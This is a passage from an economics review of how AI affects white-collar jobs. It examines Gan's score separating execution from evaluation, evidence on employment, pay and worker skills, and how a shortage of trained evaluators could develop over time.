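The distinction between execution and evaluation differs from the older one between routine and non-routine work. Execution can be routine, like data entry, or non-routine, like complex surgery. Evaluation can be routine, like checking a form against fixed criteria, or non-routine, like diagnosing an unusual fault. The execution score also differs from a measure of what AI can do. Among white-collar occupations, its correlation with Gan's own rating of AI capability was −0.35. For example, underwriters and programmers both do work that AI is good at, but underwriters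 mostly evaluate and programmers mostly execute.

In Gan's model, AI reduces the human work needed for execution, while a fixed part of evaluation stays with people:

human work needed = execution share × human work per execution task + (1 − execution share) × part of evaluation that stays human

The junior and senior bookkeepers in the table have execution shares of 72% and 39%. If half of evaluation always needs a person and AI reduces the human work in execution by 10%, the work needed falls by 8.4% in the junior's job and 5.6% in the senior's. The gap is modest because both jobs include a good deal of execution.

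The model assumes that some evaluation stays human because people must certify results and take responsibility for them. That assumption is more convincing for signing off on an audit than for matching invoices, which AI can already speed up. The model also holds the amount of work fixed, so it leaves out any extra demand that cheaper execution brings.

Gan had a language model rate all 19,265 tasks without seeing the occupation titles, then checked a random sample of 200 against four human coders. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the coders' average. But the coders differed by about 24 points on a typical task, and their individual averages ranged from 56 to 74. When Gan left out each coder in turn, the model predicted the average of the other three better than the omitted coder did. The model's ratings are therefore close to a human consensus, though people evidently disagree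 about what they are rating.

Averaging about two dozen tasks for each occupation should remove much of this noise. The audit couldn't confirm that, because only 16 of the 180 occupations in the sample contributed more than one task.

### Predicting employment and pay

Execution-heavy white-collar occupations have grown more slowly since at least 2012. Gan followed 323 groups of occupations and compared those whose execution share differed by 10 percentage points. The third column shows the same comparison for a 10-point difference in the 2023 exposure ratings, after accounting for execution and routine work.

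| Period | Slower growth per year, 10 points more execution | Slower growth per year, 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The execution gap is no larger after 2022 than it was just before the pandemic, so there is no sign that chatbots changed it. But Gan's test could only have detected a change of at least about 0.9 points a year, which is nearly as large as some of the gaps. The link between the ordinary exposure score and slower growth was significantly stronger after 2022 than during the pandemic in a version of the data that keeps the official estimation method constant, but it was not significantly stronger than in 2016–2019. The timing therefore gives more of a hint of an AI effect for the ordinary exposure score than for the skill score.

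Most of the execution gap also comes from comparing broad families of occupations, such as office support with management or healthcare. From 2019 to 2025, occupations with a 10-point higher execution share grew about 7% less, but within the same family the difference was only 1.4% and not statistically significant. Ageing populations and licensing rules could make healthcare grow faster than office work even if AI had no effect.

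O*NET already includes ratings of how much each occupation involves activities such as inspecting, monitoring, coaching and judging information against standards. Gan found that these older ratings predicted employment growth better than the new execution score. In a model with several other characteristics, the older ratings added 5.8 percentage points to the share of variation explained, compared with 1.1 for the execution score. Separating evaluation from other work may therefore help with forecasting, even if the new score adds little.

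Between 2022 and 2025, employment fell by 4.6% in occupations that scored high on both execution and Claude use, and rose by 3.4% to 6.9% in the other three combinations of high and low scores. But Gan couldn't show that the two together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. When Gan compared the same occupation across industries, execution-heavy work also didn't consistently shrink faster in industries that had adopted AI early.

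The test of seniority also found no effect. It used the Current Population Survey to compare people aged 22 to 30 with those aged 35 to 64, and younger workers' employment did not fall further behind older workers' in execution-heavy occupations after 2022. Like unemployment records, the test misses graduates who never got a first job, so it provides little evidence about hiring.

No skill score in these studies has clearly predicted employment better than both ordinary exposure scores and education. The evidence for sorting by skill is stronger for pay. The expertise that exposed tasks require can explain why pay rises in one job and falls in another with the same number of exposed tasks, and two studies with very different data support this explanation. Gan's execution score fits the pay data less well. Execution-heavy occupations had faster wage growth despite slower job growth, possibly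 because their lowest-paid workers left first.

### Workers with different strengths

Two people with the same duties can face different risks from AI. Suppose a job is half data entry and half client work, and pay follows average performance. Ana is rated 8 at data entry and 4 at client work, while Ben is rated 4 and 8, so both average 6. If AI takes over data entry and the job becomes all client work, Ana's average falls to 4 and Ben's rises to 8. Any exposure score based only on the job's tasks, even one that sorts tasks by skill, would be the same for both.

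Freund and Mann study this kind of change and find that exposure doesn't always lower wages. Some workers in exposed jobs earn more as their work shifts towards their strengths, including people who are good at coordination. These effects are hard to forecast because few records cover a worker's full range of skills, including those the current job doesn't use.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) build a model in which a worker's productivity depends on how well several skills match each task. Workers learn on the job and can change occupation. AI can speed up a task, make it simpler or automate it, and in their results simplification is the main reason pay inequality falls. This result agrees with Hosseini and Lichtinger on the effect of lower entry barriers, although the two models differ in how workers choose and learn their jobs.

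*AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) uses German records to compare individual workers' earnings and job stability from 2017 to 2023 in places where employers' demand for AI skills grew at different rates. It found no meaningful effect on average, but workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, while non-experts often lost. *Figure of the Month* (Storm) adds that the largest gains were in jobs that involve dealing with people, such as sales and consulting, and not in traditional IT roles.

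A forecast of almost no change in average earnings would have been correct but would have missed who gained and who lost. However, most of the data predate chatbots, and employers' demand for AI skills is different from AI's ability to do a worker's tasks. The result is stronger evidence for looking at expertise within occupations than for using any particular skill score.

### Employers hire for whole jobs

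A bookkeeping firm that hires someone for their judgement also has to pay for the rest of their working week. If AI takes over most of the execution, the firm has to decide whether to employ fewer juniors, give them more checking to do, or give the remaining work to seniors. A skill score doesn't predict that choice, because the choice depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

Employers can change the skills they want without changing the job title, so a forecaster who counted only the number of people in each occupation would miss the change. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, conclude that AI is changing the skills required within occupations instead of replacing jobs. In the US, *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills* examined advertisements from 378 public companies between 2021 and 2023. Employers asked for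 36.7% more cognitive skills in roles that explicitly relied on generative AI. Some of those roles may have been more demanding before AI arrived, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

### Choosing the categories in advance

Different ways of sorting skills can make opposite predictions about the same task. The table shows one plausible classification of the bookkeeping tasks.

| Task | Knowledge | Expertise within the job | Function |
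|---|---|---|---|
| Entering transactions | Codified | Low | Execution |
| Matching invoices | Codified | Low | Evaluation |
| Reconciling bank records | Mostly codified | High | Evaluation |
| Preparing payroll | Codified | Medium | Execution |
| Answering clients' questions | Mostly tacit | High | Mixed |

A forecaster who chooses the skill category after seeing the result can explain almost any outcome. For example, the forecaster could say that matching invoices uses codified knowledge if the invoice specialist lost work to AI, or call it evaluation if the specialist kept the work.

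The payroll study's finding about young workers fits all of the classifications, so it can't show which one is right. Juniors tend to have codified knowledge, do easier tasks and execute more than they evaluate. Invoice matching would be a better test, because the classifications lead to different predictions about it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by finalising their ratings before they look at employment data. Gan published the scoring rules and applied them to task descriptions from November 2021, before ChatGPT. Using the 2026 descriptions instead made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.996 between the two sets of occupation scores. But Gan acknowledges having already seen the employment results when choosing which measure of industry AI adoption to emphasise. A stronger test would use ratings published today to predict future changes in hiring and pay.

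### Where evaluators come from

Cheaper execution can increase the need for people who evaluate, at least at first. Gan describes the pressure on them with a simple formula:

share of work checked = automatic share + (1 − automatic share) × (human checking capacity ÷ capacity needed)

Suppose software can fully check 20% of a firm's output, and its staff have time to check half of the rest. The firm then checks 60% in total. If AI doubles the output and the firm hires no more checkers, the share checked falls to 40%. If software could check everything, the share would stay at 100%.

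Peer review at an AI conference is one example of how organisations respond. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The organisers kept the number of reviews at about four per paper, partly by requiring each submission from 2025 onwards to have an author who could review. Average review length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Gan doesn't attribute these changes to AI alone, since the field was growing and the rules changed, but they show that an organisation can find more evaluators and still get shorter reviews.

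If people learn to evaluate bookkeeping by first doing it, a firm couldn't recruit experienced evaluators so quickly. A senior bookkeeper who spots a wrong entry may recognise it from years of entering transactions. Klein Teeselink likewise describes junior work in general as an exchange in which employers get tedious work done cheaply and young people gain expertise. If AI does that work, employers may want the senior bookkeeper's skill today while fewer people acquire it.

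Gan's model shows why the shortage would take so long to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators and loses 3.3% of them each year, so it needs 33 newly trained replacements a year. If the number of juniors entering the profession halves, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 until the smaller group finishes training. It then falls slowly towards 500, reaching about 750 roughly 21 years later. The remaining seniors may also be worse at evaluation if AI did the work they would have practised on.

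The first part of this prediction follows from arithmetic if the drop in hiring lasts and firms can't train people another way. The second part depends on whether practice at execution teaches evaluation, which Gan's data can't show. Testing it will require tracking today's juniors for many years and measuring how well they judge other people's work, or AI's, once they are senior.
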